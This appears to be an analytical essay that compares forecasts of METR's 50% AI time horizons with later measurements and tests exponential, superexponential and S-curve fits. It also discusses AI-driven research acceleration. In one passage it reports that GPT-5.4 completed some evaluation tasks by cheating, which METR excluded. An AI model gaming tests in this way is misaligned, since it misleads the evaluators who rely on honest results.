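The seven-month and four-month lines only extend a rate. Several people and groups also forecast specific time horizons for specific dates, and most of those dates have now passed. Each score is the number of doublings by which the measured horizon exceeded the forecast, so a positive score means the forecast was too low. Forecasters who expected a leap in 2025 were too high. Most forecasts for 2026 were too low, by up to one doubling, until Claude Opus 4.6 came out and at least one forecaster overcorrected.

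### Forecasts for mid-2025

Ryan Greenblatt's case for very fast progress in 2025 is the earliest of these, though Greenblatt never offered it as the most likely outcome. Greenblatt argued that AI companies were still spending little computing power on reinforcement learning, so they could scale it up quickly, and that OpenAI might not yet have used it to train agents that write software. Larger pretraining runs might also start to produce gains after some had gone wrong. In an August 2025 essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt put the 50% horizon in that scenario at eight hours by then.

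GPT-5's horizon was 2.3 hours, 1.8 doublings short of eight hours. No model had a measured horizon above eight hours until Opus 4.6 in February 2026, six months later. The scenario also included a score of 75–80% on Cybench, a set of professional cybersecurity competition problems. According to Epoch AI, models reached 82% by the end of 2025, less than five months later than in the scenario.

Greenblatt had already backed away from the fast scenario in July, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 were weaker than it implied and OpenAI had released nothing much better than o3. GPT-5 was due within weeks. Greenblatt took o3's horizon of 1.5 hours, doubled it for the four months between the two releases, and trimmed the result from 3 hours to 2.75, partly because of early reports about GPT-5. METR's 138 minutes gives a gap of −0.3. On the later TH1.1 suite, GPT-5's horizon is 214 minutes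 and the gap is +0.4. The forecast therefore lies between METR's two measurements of the same model, and it's hard to ask for more than that from a forecast of a single release. (Greenblatt had first written 3.5 hours, after mistaking o3's horizon for two hours.)

In April 2025, users of Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, could bet on *Will METR's "50%-task-completion time horizon" SotA double in under 7 months?* The question was whether the record would go from 40 to 80 minutes within seven months of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release. The 40 minutes was the trend line's value on the release date, but the model's measured horizon was already 59 minutes, which made the target easier to reach. o3 reached it after 51 days. GPT-5 met the stricter standard of double the measured 59 minutes after 164 days, also within seven months.

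### The curve in AI 2027

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. An accompanying graph showed 80% time horizons growing superexponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before, and reaching about four hours at the end of 2025.

In August METR measured GPT-5's 80% horizon at 25 minutes. A forum reader called this strong evidence against the superexponential model, which would have required an AI with a horizon almost ten times as long to appear within five months. One of the scenario's authors replied that the curve on the graph was a simplified version of the group's model, apologised for it, and accepted that people could reasonably judge the group by it. The author still thought that GPT-5 did not strongly contradict the model's central path to a superhuman coder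 in March 2027. The model had mishandled AI's own contribution to research, and fixing this mistake made that path fit past AI models much better and GPT-5 slightly worse.

The reader was right on the published curve. GPT-5.2 had the longest 80% horizon of any model released in 2025, at 55 minutes, which is 2.1 doublings short of four hours. Claude Mythos Preview, four months later, was still a little short at 3.1 hours.

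*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's assessment of its own forecasts, found that the 80% horizon had moved at 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the graph, which the group calls erroneous. The horizon had moved at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the group's April 2025 model, after an adjustment for METR's change of task suite. Across all the numerical predictions in the scenario, the group put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. The 0.66 figure is the relevant one for judging the public forecast, since nobody outside the group was looking at the other trajectory in April 2025.

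The end of 2025 was also too early to test a curve like this. The same central trajectory puts the 80% horizon at about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. Getting there from 55 minutes takes seven doublings in a year, one every 52 days. In November, METR reported a 50% horizon of about 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra. That usually corresponds to an 80% horizon of about eight hours, 3.9 doublings below the forecast. The group's newer model includes a trajectory, built by hand to match the scenario's speed, that reaches about a year of work by the end of 2026. If a year is 2,000 hours, that is eight doublings above the eight-hour estimate.

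Both trajectories show what the scenario would require, but Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, expected slower progress. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

### Bets on the end of 2025

AI Digest's survey of forecasts for 2025, the best known of its kind, had no question about time horizons. It was already collecting answers in December 2024, three months before METR published the measure. Epoch AI compared the 421 participants' answers with the results on five benchmarks. The median forecast was almost exactly right on RE-Bench (1.1 against an actual 1.13) and FrontierMath (40% against 40.7%). It was too low on Cybench and on a test of computer use, and too high on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs (88% against 80.9%). The errors went in both directions, so the group had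 no general tendency to expect too much or too little of the models.

The closest thing to a horizon question for 2025 was the Manifold market *Will the METR long-horizons have a >6 month doubling time*. In October 2025, its traders gave an 84% chance that the horizon's doubling time would exceed six months over some period of at least four months before 2026. This happened on TH1, where the record horizon had a doubling time of 247 days, or about eight months, from o3 in April to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 19 November. Opus 4.5 ended the slowdown five days later with a horizon 67% longer, and growth did not return to the old trend in 2026.

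Another forecast of the 80% horizon for December 2025 was also too high. After systems from OpenAI and Google reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a forum writer extrapolated a doubling time of 3.45 months and predicted 98 minutes. GPT-5.2's measured horizon was 55 minutes, a gap of −0.8. The same writer reported that Sam Altman expected horizons of days in 2026. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a work week fits that, but "days" is too vague to score.

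### What METR's own people projected

METR's staff mostly forecast by extending trend lines, and their forecasts were close to what was later measured. One employee wrote in April 2025 that a doubling time of 3.5 months would bring 16-hour horizons in another 12 months. Mythos Preview came out on 7 April 2026 with a horizon of at least 16 hours. *The Customer Is the Builder* reports that METR's data file gives 17.4 hours, but METR doesn't trust its task suite above 16. In September 2025, David Rein calculated that models would reach four hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.5 reached 4.8 hours, a gap of +0.3 doublings. Both people were calculating what a given rate would imply, and neither claimed to know that the rate would hold.

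In November 2025, as part of its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR also projected an upper limit on how capable OpenAI's models could become in the next six months if trends held. The calculation had three steps.

- METR resampled its data many times. Each sample gave a growth rate for OpenAI's models and a horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.
- In each sample it extended that growth rate from the model's horizon, but started the clock about two months before the release date, in case OpenAI had equally capable models internally by then.
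- For each future date it took the value that only 2.5% of the samples exceeded.

The forecast ceiling for April 2026, a 97.5th percentile, was 13 hours 25 minutes, and METR thought most ways of doing the calculation would give a ceiling below 20 hours. OpenAI's longest measured horizon by then was GPT-5.2's 5.9 hours, 1.2 doublings below the ceiling. If METR had counted the tasks GPT-5.4 completed by cheating, that model's horizon would have been 13 hours, still just under the ceiling.

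Anthropic's Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of 16 hours or more, exceeded METR's ceiling of 13 hours 25 minutes by at least a quarter of a doubling. This isn't strictly a miss, because METR had fitted its growth rates only to OpenAI's models. But it shows that a safety argument based on one company's trend is little help in predicting what the leading company will have in six months. METR also could not check the ceiling with the tasks it had at the time, because a composite of all its agents, taking the best agent's result on every task, had a horizon of only about 10 hours.

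The original paper made the longest-range forecast, extending the trend to month-long tasks (167 working hours) in about 2030. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa called this date and the doubling time of six to seven months the paper's most important numbers, and thought it had done well on them. But he also wrote that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since publication, whereas a seven-month doubling time would give a factor of 2.4. The 2030 date now looks late. If GPT-6 Astra's 40-hour horizon is right, month-long tasks are 2.1 doublings away, and even a return to the seven-month pace from November 2026 would reach them in early February 2028.

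### Predicting Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex from other benchmarks

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day in February 2026. Before METR had published time horizons for either model, one forecaster tried to estimate them from scores on other tests. The forecaster added four newer benchmarks to the Epoch Capabilities Index, because some recent models had scores on little else, and refitted the index. The forecaster then used eight models from 2025 to fit a line between index score and the logarithm of the METR horizon. The line reproduced the horizons of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 very closely.

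The forecaster had little data on the two new models. The only benchmark they shared was Terminal-Bench 2.0, where GPT-5.3-Codex scored 65% and Opus 4.6 scored 63%. The fit still put Opus 4.6 far ahead, largely because of its very high score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. The forecaster didn't believe this result and suspected that each company had published the scores that suited it. The final guesses were 8.7 hours for Opus 4.6 and about 8.25 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex. The forecaster's Twitter followers had guessed, on average, 7.9 hours for Opus 4.6 and 8.7 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex.

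METR's corrected figures are 12 hours and 5.8 hours. The forecaster's gaps are +0.5 and −0.5, and the followers' are +0.6 and −0.6. The raw fit correctly gave Opus 4.6 a large lead, but the forecaster's own judgement removed most of it.

A correction followed on 20 February, the day METR published its estimate for Opus 4.6. Google had just released Gemini 3.1 Pro with many benchmark scores, which changed the index's difficulty estimates for two of the added benchmarks. ARC-AGI-2 now counted as easier, so Opus 4.6 lost its advantage. The refitted model put GPT-5.3-Codex slightly ahead of Opus 4.6 and forecast 11 hours for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The new data made the forecast worse, as METR measured Gemini 3.1 Pro at 6.4 hours (a gap of −0.8) and Opus 4.6's horizon at twice GPT-5.3-Codex's.

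A calculation from the Epoch index, made after Opus 4.5's release, had also implied a shorter horizon than METR's, at about 200 minutes compared with 289. Both cases concern Anthropic's strongest models at 50% success, where METR's own alternative methods also tend to give shorter horizons. At least part of the gap may therefore come from METR overestimating these horizons.

### The record in 2026

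In Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?*, traders bet on the longest 50% horizon of any model released by 31 August 2026. On METR's usual scoring, the longest is Mythos Preview's, in the bracket from 16 to 24 hours. In December 2025 traders gave that bracket an 11% chance and gave 42% to horizons under eight hours, which would have meant a doubling time of seven months or more since GPT-5. By February 2026 the odds on the 16-to-24-hour bracket had risen only to 16%, though the median forecast had moved from about 9 hours to about 13.

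Ajeya Cotra, who placed third among the 421 participants in AI Digest's survey for 2025, made the most detailed forecast for the end of 2026. On 14 January, in the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra forecast the longest 50% horizon that METR would report by 31 December, giving a median of 24 hours and a 20th percentile of 15 hours. At the 80th percentile, the horizon would be too long for METR to bound accurately, but its actual length would be "probably around 40 hours". The long-run trend implied somewhat under 20 hours, and Cotra raised that to 24 because growth might have sped up. Reaching the median from Opus 4.5's 4 hours 49 minutes would require the horizon to double every 173 days.

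As of early December, the longest reported horizon is GPT-6 Astra's, at about 40 hours. That is 0.7 doublings above Cotra's median forecast and at the top of the stated range. Any longer horizon that METR reports before the end of the year would be above the range.

Other forecasters were lower still. In February, traders in Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* had a median forecast of about 20 hours, a gap of +1.0, and gave a 14% chance to anything above 40 hours. In an informal poll on the year-end record, METR's staff put the average chance of passing 16 hours at 68% and of passing 32 hours at 29%. The frontier passed both thresholds. Only twelve people answered the 16-hour question and ten the 32-hour one. Many expected METR not to publish a usable number, and they put the chance that it would at only about 60%.

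Cotra gave up on the January forecast on 5 March, after Opus 4.6's result. Of the 19 software tasks in METR's data that should take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once and four reliably. With ten months of progress still to come, Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would fail half of all 24-hour tasks at the end of the year. Cotra, who by then worked at METR, guessed in the second Planned Obsolescence (2026) post that the true horizon on tasks like METR's would be over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it.

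GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours is at least 1.3 doublings below the new guess, a gap almost twice the size of the January error and in the opposite direction. Part of the gap is due to timing, because the guess was for 31 December and OpenAI released the model in September. Going from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to 100 by the end of the year takes a doubling every 108 days, almost exactly the 3.6 months that METR estimated in November. At that pace, the time horizon would have been 46 to 55 hours in September, so the model was at most half a doubling short. The rest of the gap is growth forecast for the last months of the year, for which METR has published nothing newer.

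### Forecasts of the pace

A forecast of the doubling time doesn't depend on which model METR tests next. Such forecasts can be compared with METR's November estimate of 3.6 months, or about 110 days.

In August 2025, Greenblatt guessed that time horizons would double every 170 days, which implied two-week tasks around the start of 2028. Extrapolating from GPT-5 at that rate underpredicts Opus 4.5's horizon by 0.4 doublings and Mythos Preview's by at least 0.7. It gives 18 to 20 hours for September 2026, about half of GPT-6 Astra's horizon. Greenblatt also gave a 25% chance that models would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was 3.1 hours, so reaching that level in time requires a doubling every 110 days from April 2026. METR estimates that 50% horizons are currently doubling at that pace, so the forecast would roughly come true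 if 80% horizons did the same.

The AI Futures Project made the same mistake, though its scenario erred in the opposite direction. Its median doubling time had been 5.5 months. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut this to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5, citing TH1.1's faster trend and the new models that had stayed on it. Both figures are still longer than 3.6 months.

Play-money traders on Manifold did better. The odds in *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* imply a median doubling time of about 3.9 months. They may already reflect some of the year's results, though, which would make them weaker evidence of forecasting skill.

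*METR Time Horizons* (2026), a forum essay from early that year, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year. It forecast a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of companies' computing budgets. A 3.6-month doubling time is still tenfold a year, so the slowdown hadn't come by November, though the forecast extends through 2027.

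Greenblatt's largest admitted error was underestimating how much longer time horizons are on software tasks with easily checked results than on METR's suite. Greenblatt had expected 50% horizons on these tasks to be about four times longer, but in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimated that they were around 20 times longer. The difference is 2.3 doublings, but both figures are Greenblatt's estimates, and METR has measured neither.

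### The lines against the forecasters

*The Customer Is the Builder* fits a trend to models from 2023–2024 and compares it with the eight frontier models that came afterwards. All eight had longer 50% horizons than the fit predicted, and the median ratio of measured to predicted horizon was 3.6, or 1.8 doublings. The fit stops before Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the ratio includes that model's lead over the old trend. Comparisons with the seven-month line don't include that lead. The study's confidence bands cover variation between models but not the uncertainty from METR's choice of tasks.

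The same study made two forecasts in October 2026, a month before METR's update. Its fit to all models since 2023 predicted a 40-hour horizon around December 2026, and its fit since 2019 predicted one in November 2027. GPT-6 Astra was about three months ahead of the first date and 14 months ahead of the second.

The table compares the people's forecasts with the two fixed lines. It treats Mythos Preview's horizon as exactly 16 hours and GPT-6 Astra's as 40 hours.

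| Forecast | Predicted (hours) | Measured (hours) | Gap | Gap to four-month line | Gap to seven-month line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, July 2025: GPT-5 | 2.75 | 2.3 | −0.3 | 0.0 | +0.5 |
| Rein, September 2025: record at end of 2025 | 4 | 4.8 | +0.3 | −0.2 | +0.9 |
| Manifold, December 2025: record by August 2026 | about 9 | 16 | +0.8 | −0.5 | +1.4 |
| Manifold, February 2026: record by August 2026 | about 13 | 16 | +0.3 | −0.5 | +1.4 |
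| Benchmark-based, February 2026: Opus 4.6 | 8.7 | 12 | +0.5 | +0.7 | +2.0 |
| Benchmark-based, February 2026: GPT-5.3-Codex | 8.25 | 5.8 | −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.9 |
| Cotra, January 2026: record at end of 2026 | 24 | 40 | +0.7 | −0.2 | +2.2 |
| Manifold, February 2026: record at end of 2026 | about 20 | 40 | +1.0 | −0.2 | +2.2 |
| Cotra, March 2026: record at end of 2026 | over 100 | 40 | below −1.3 | −0.2 | +2.2 |

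If Cotra's March guess is taken as 100 hours, every forecast in the table was closer to the measured time horizon than the seven-month line. The four-month line was at least as close as the forecaster in seven of the nine rows, and its error never exceeded 0.7 doublings. For the two models released in February 2026, a forecaster who rebuilt an index of benchmarks did about as well on average as extending a straight trend line.

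The forecasts for the end of 2026 look like a compromise between the seven-month and four-month lines. By 31 December those lines reach 9 and 46 hours, and their midpoint on a log scale is 20 hours, the same as the Manifold median. A forecast in the middle was reasonable for somebody who couldn't tell which rate was right. It was also cautious, because by January the four-month line was already within a fifth of a doubling of Opus 4.5's time horizon, while the seven-month line was about a doubling below it.

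## Whether growth is exponential, faster exponential or superexponential

The records set after March 2025 rule out steady growth at the old seven-month doubling time. They fit a faster exponential that doubles every 110 to 120 days. There are too few records, and METR's measurements are too noisy, to show whether the doubling time is still shrinking or will soon lengthen again.

### The records in one table

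The table lists every model that set a record 50% time horizon on TH1.1 after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, plus GPT-6 Astra, which METR measured with its longer tasks (TH2). The figures from November 2025 onwards include METR's March 2026 software correction. Both lines start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60-minute time horizon.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Gap to seven-month line | Gap to four-month line |
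|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 2.0 hours | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 3.6 hours | +1.1 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 3.7 hours | +0.6 | −0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 4.9 hours | +1.0 | +0.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 5.9 hours | +1.2 | +0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 12 hours | +2.0 | +0.7 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | at least 16 hours | at least +2.1 | at least +0.7 |
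| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about 40 hours | +2.7 | +0.8 |

GPT-6 Astra's gaps from the two trend lines assume a date of 1 September. If the date is instead 20 November, when METR published the result, the model is 2.3 doublings above the seven-month line and 0.1 above the four-month line. Grok 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max held the record only on the older suite, TH1. On that suite, Grok 4 was 0.3 doublings above the seven-month line and 0.1 below the four-month line, while GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was 0.4 above the seven-month line and 0.6 below the four-month line.

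The gaps to the seven-month line grew from about one doubling in 2025 to more than two in 2026. If horizons were still doubling every seven months, the gaps would scatter around a fixed value. The gaps to the four-month line stay between −0.3 and +0.8 throughout. The last three are all near the top of that range, which could be the start of a further acceleration or just noise.

A least-squares line through these eight models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives a doubling time of 110 days with the September date for GPT-6 Astra, or 121 days with the November date, eleven weeks later. A typical model is about a third of a doubling away from the line. Adding a term for curvature bends the line slightly upward with the September date, which would mean growth is speeding up, and slightly downward with the November date, which would mean it is slowing down. Neither bend is statistically distinguishable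 from zero.

The choice of statistical method also affects the estimated growth rate. The alternative curves that METR tried in March 2026 mainly shorten recent models' horizons, by up to 35%. Shortening Opus 4.6's horizon by 35% would lengthen the doubling time between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6 from 97 days to 117, which is still much shorter than the earlier seven months.

### Four possible shapes

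In the formulas below, *H*₀ is the horizon at the start and *t* is the time since then.

**One exponential.** The doubling time *D* never changes:

$$H(t) = H_0 \, 2^{t/D}$$

**An exponential whose rate rose once.** The doubling time is *D*₁ until some date *t*\* and a shorter *D*₂ afterwards. On a logarithmic chart this is two straight lines joined at a corner:

$$H(t) = H_0 \, 2^{t^*/D_1} \, 2^{(t-t^*)/D_2} \quad \text{for } t > t^*$$

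**Superexponential growth.** Each doubling takes a fixed fraction *r* of the time the previous one took. If the first takes *D*, then *n* doublings take

$$T_n = D\,(1 + r + r^2 + \dots + r^{n-1}) = D\,\frac{1-r^n}{1-r}$$

Suppose the first doubling takes seven months and each one takes 10% less time than the last, so *r* = 0.9. The doublings take 7, 6.3, 5.67 months and so on. Ten of them take 46 months in total, twenty take 61 and thirty take 67. As the number of doublings grows without limit, the total approaches 7/(1 − 0.9) = 70 months, so the formula gives an infinite horizon at that point. A real quantity could follow such a curve for years, but not all the way to 70 months.

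**An S-curve.** Growth starts out exponential and levels off at a ceiling *C*:

$$H(t) = \frac{C}{1+e^{-\delta(t-t_0)}}$$

On an S-curve, the growth rate at any moment is *δ*(1 − *H*/*C*), where *H* is the horizon and *C* is the ceiling. When the horizon is a tenth of the ceiling, the doubling time is 11% longer than at the beginning. At half the ceiling, the curve's inflection point, it is twice as long. An S-curve therefore looks almost exactly like an exponential until the horizon is within about a factor of ten of the ceiling.

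### The test METR ran in 2025

METR compared linear, hyperbolic and exponential curves on the models released from early 2019 to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better than the other two. A hyperbola reaches infinity at a finite date, and in its simplest form each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Its worse fit is therefore little evidence against milder superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 5 or 10% less time than the one before.

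METR gives a different reason for not using a logistic curve (the S-curve above). It has seen no evidence that growth is slowing, and when the data cover only the left side of the curve, small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

Later measurements give a different result. The table below splits the whole record at two models, using TH1.1 horizons except for GPT-2, which METR measured only on TH1.

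| From | To | Doublings | Days | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2.4 seconds, February 2019) | GPT-4 Turbo (3.6 minutes, November 2023) | 6.5 | 1,726 | 266 days |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (60 minutes, February 2025) | 4.1 | 476 | 117 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-6 Astra (about 40 hours, September 2026) | 5.3 | 554 | 104 days |

With the November date for GPT-6 Astra, the last figure is 119 days. The doubling time more than halved around the end of 2023 and has hardly changed since, which fits a single rise in the growth rate. Steady superexponential growth should also have noticeably shortened the doubling time between the second and third periods.

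This split was chosen with knowledge of the results, and GPT-4 Turbo is a convenient dividing point because its horizon was no longer than that of GPT-4, released eight months earlier. Splitting at GPT-4 instead gives doubling times that fall steadily from 231 to 174 to 104 days, which looks much more like superexponential growth. The same data can therefore support either a faster exponential or a superexponential trend, depending on whether the flat months of 2023 are counted in the old period or the new one.

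The speed-up in 2024 may also have been smaller than it looks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* finds that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases, because tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30 are almost equally hard for AI. Models went from 3 to 30 minutes mostly during 2024, so some of that year's fast growth came from the scale. If the scale explained all of it, growth should have slowed once horizons passed half an hour, but the next six doublings, to about 40 hours, came about as quickly.

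### The case for one speed-up

The most careful test for a break in the trend is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), which used four measures of ability: METR's horizon on TH1.1, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola. It took the logarithm of the horizon first, so a straight line for that measure means exponential growth.

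Epoch judged the curves by how well they predicted models left out of the fit. It fitted each curve to the early models, measured its errors on the models released in the following six months, then added one more model to the fit and repeated the process. For METR's horizon, the first fit stopped at January 2024. This test is much closer to real forecasting than checking how well a curve matches the points it was fitted to, which nearly always favors a curve with more parameters.

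Progress on three of the four measures had sped up since 2023. The best fit across those three was two straight lines, one for reasoning models (those trained to work through a problem at length before answering) and one for other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Progress on WeirdML, the fourth measure, had not sped up, though it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

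Epoch's result favours a one-time change over gradual acceleration, but not decisively. Several accelerating curves also did well on each measure, so Epoch says it cannot determine a growth rate. The cause is also unclear from the data, because within a few months companies started to use more reinforcement learning, let models use more computing power on each answer and trained them to write out their reasoning.

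The usual explanation for the faster pace is reinforcement learning, and the pattern across measures fits it. The measures that sped up rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. WeirdML, by contrast, gives models five attempts to submit code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. If this explanation is right, the faster pace should be temporary. A company that uses 1% of its computing power for reinforcement learning can increase that share a hundredfold, but after that the amount can grow only as fast as its total computing power. The forum essay that forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 is based on this reasoning.

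No slowdown had appeared by November 2026, perhaps partly because companies sped up at different times. In a late-2026 post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist separates the ECI record by company. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in the second half of 2024, and because OpenAI was leading the field, the industry's rate appeared to double too. Anthropic's rate didn't change until late 2025, when it roughly doubled, and Anthropic then caught up and took the lead. Each company sped up once, and nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's speedup shouldn't be the same reinforcement-learning gain arriving later.

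METR's measurements give some evidence that growth has sped up. The longest time horizon of any Anthropic model doubled every 119 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, and every 78 days or less between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview. But the second rate covers only four and a half months and depends on models at the limit of what TH1.1 can measure.

On this account, the industry's record should settle into steady exponential growth once every leading company has made the change. Until then, the record could keep growing quickly for longer than any single company's speed-up lasts, because each new leader's speed-up starts from roughly the level where the previous leader's ended.

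### The case for continuing acceleration

The rival explanation is that AI systems now do much of the research that improves AI systems. Each generation would then shorten the time needed to build the next, which could make growth superexponential.

The main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concluded that progress at Anthropic since October 2025 had been about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI's own contribution. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the interval as 1.3 to 3 times the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. (RSI means recursive self-improvement.) METR measured progress with an internal version of ECI, not time horizons.

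Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain about it. The lower end of the interval, 1.3 times, would be a modest change.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out what a doubled pace would require. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment.

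- A model's ability depends on its training compute and on better methods, which act like a multiplier on that compute. If compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
- Better methods come from researchers' work and from computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, doubling the output from extra work alone takes four times as much work, and tripling it takes nine times as much.
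- Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. After several months at the faster pace, the multiplier on researchers' work must be larger still, perhaps ten.

Anthropic staff informally estimate that AI multiplies their work by about 12, close to Cotra's figure. Cotra argues that progress could compound very quickly if the multiplier keeps growing with each generation of models.

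A speed-up of this kind need not lead to superexponential growth, as the last step of the calculation shows. Ideas keep getting harder to find, so AI's contribution has to keep rising just to hold a doubled pace. The doubling time falls further only if the contribution rises faster than that. Time horizons could therefore keep doubling every 110 days even while AI does a rapidly growing share of the research.

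A second piece of evidence is pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) studied the figures OpenAI published for 13 of its models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast.

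If AI progress as a whole had sped up sevenfold, the speedup should have appeared in time horizons. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, the records of early 2026, had long horizons for their dates, but from Mythos Preview to GPT-6 Astra the horizon doubled no faster than every 111 days. Two broader measures, ECI and METR's own capability index, also show no break at that point, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article. Three METR researchers suggested in early December that models also differ in how well they use longer outputs, and that OpenAI's models have shifted between the two kinds of progress over time. METR presents this as a hypothesis.

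In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Kaplan reports that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised models' abilities but left the loss almost unchanged. So the loss would not have shown the speed-up of 2024, and its sharp drop in 2026 may have a different cause.

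gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests an ordinary one. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem around March 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research at once. The horizons of OpenAI's models fit this account. They stayed just under six hours from December 2025 to March 2026 and reached about 40 hours by September. Measured across the whole period from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, the doubling time is 112 days, the same as the industry's. A catch-up of this kind is fast while it lasts and then ends.

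### A competing curve that levels off

Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that the data supported a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted an S-curve to METR's 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and found an inflection point of 6 June 2025. The curve's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

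Most of that advantage comes from how Ge and colleagues measured error. They squared the differences in minutes, while METR's method uses the logarithm of the horizon. A 20% miss on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes adds about 1,200 to the sum of squared errors, while a twofold miss on GPT-2's 2.4 seconds adds about 0.002. The S-curve therefore fits the last few models closely, and the models from 2019 to 2023 barely affect it. Ge and colleagues say the comparison isn't fair, because the curves were fitted by different methods and to the same points used to score them.

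They also proposed a model with more structure. A model's horizon is the product of a base ability, from pretraining, and a gain from reasoning, and each follows its own S-curve:

$$h = \gamma_1 \, b(t)\,\big(1 + \gamma_2\, r(t)\big)$$

Here *b* and *r* are the two S-curves, and *r* counts only for reasoning models. The product of staggered S-curves can look exponential for a long time, because one technology speeds up while another levels off. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves keeps growing until the last one passes its inflection point and then flattens. On this view, only a new breakthrough as large as reasoning can keep the exponential going. The fit put the inflection point for base ability in November 2024 and the one for reasoning on 6 June 2026. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off.

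Models measured since then have contradicted both curves. An S-curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point. The first curve's inflection point is 6 June 2025, when the record horizon was around 100 minutes, so that curve levels off at a little over three hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released five days after the last model in the paper's data, passed that ceiling, and METR had published its estimate seven weeks before the paper came out. Opus 4.5's wide confidence interval left room for doubt, but the lower bound for Opus 4.6 is five hours.

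The second curve allows more growth. It roughly matches the old trend in June 2026, at four to five hours, and its reasoning factor can at most double after the factor's inflection, so the curve should stay below about ten hours. Opus 4.6's estimate was already 12 hours in February, Mythos Preview's interval starts at 8.5 hours, and GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about 40 hours.

Their more general point, that data alone can't rule out either a plateau or continued exponential growth, still holds. They wrote that their aim was to show how fragile the exponential forecast is. An S-curve with a ceiling of 400 hours fits every measurement to date nearly as well as an exponential. By the time the horizon reached 40 hours, that curve would have lengthened a 110-day doubling time to only 122 days.

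One superexponential curve starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, doubles in four months the first time and takes 10% less time for each later doubling. It gives time horizons of 5.3 hours for Opus 4.5, 9 hours for Opus 4.6 and 14 hours for Mythos Preview, all within half a doubling of METR's estimates. For GPT-6 Astra, it gives 54 hours on 1 September, which is also close, but 125 hours on 20 November, which is 1.6 doublings too high. The curve reaches infinity in June 2028.

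### What slower compute growth would do

All of these curves extrapolate from dates. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) instead tie the horizon to its inputs and ask what happens if companies can't keep increasing their computing power at the recent rate.

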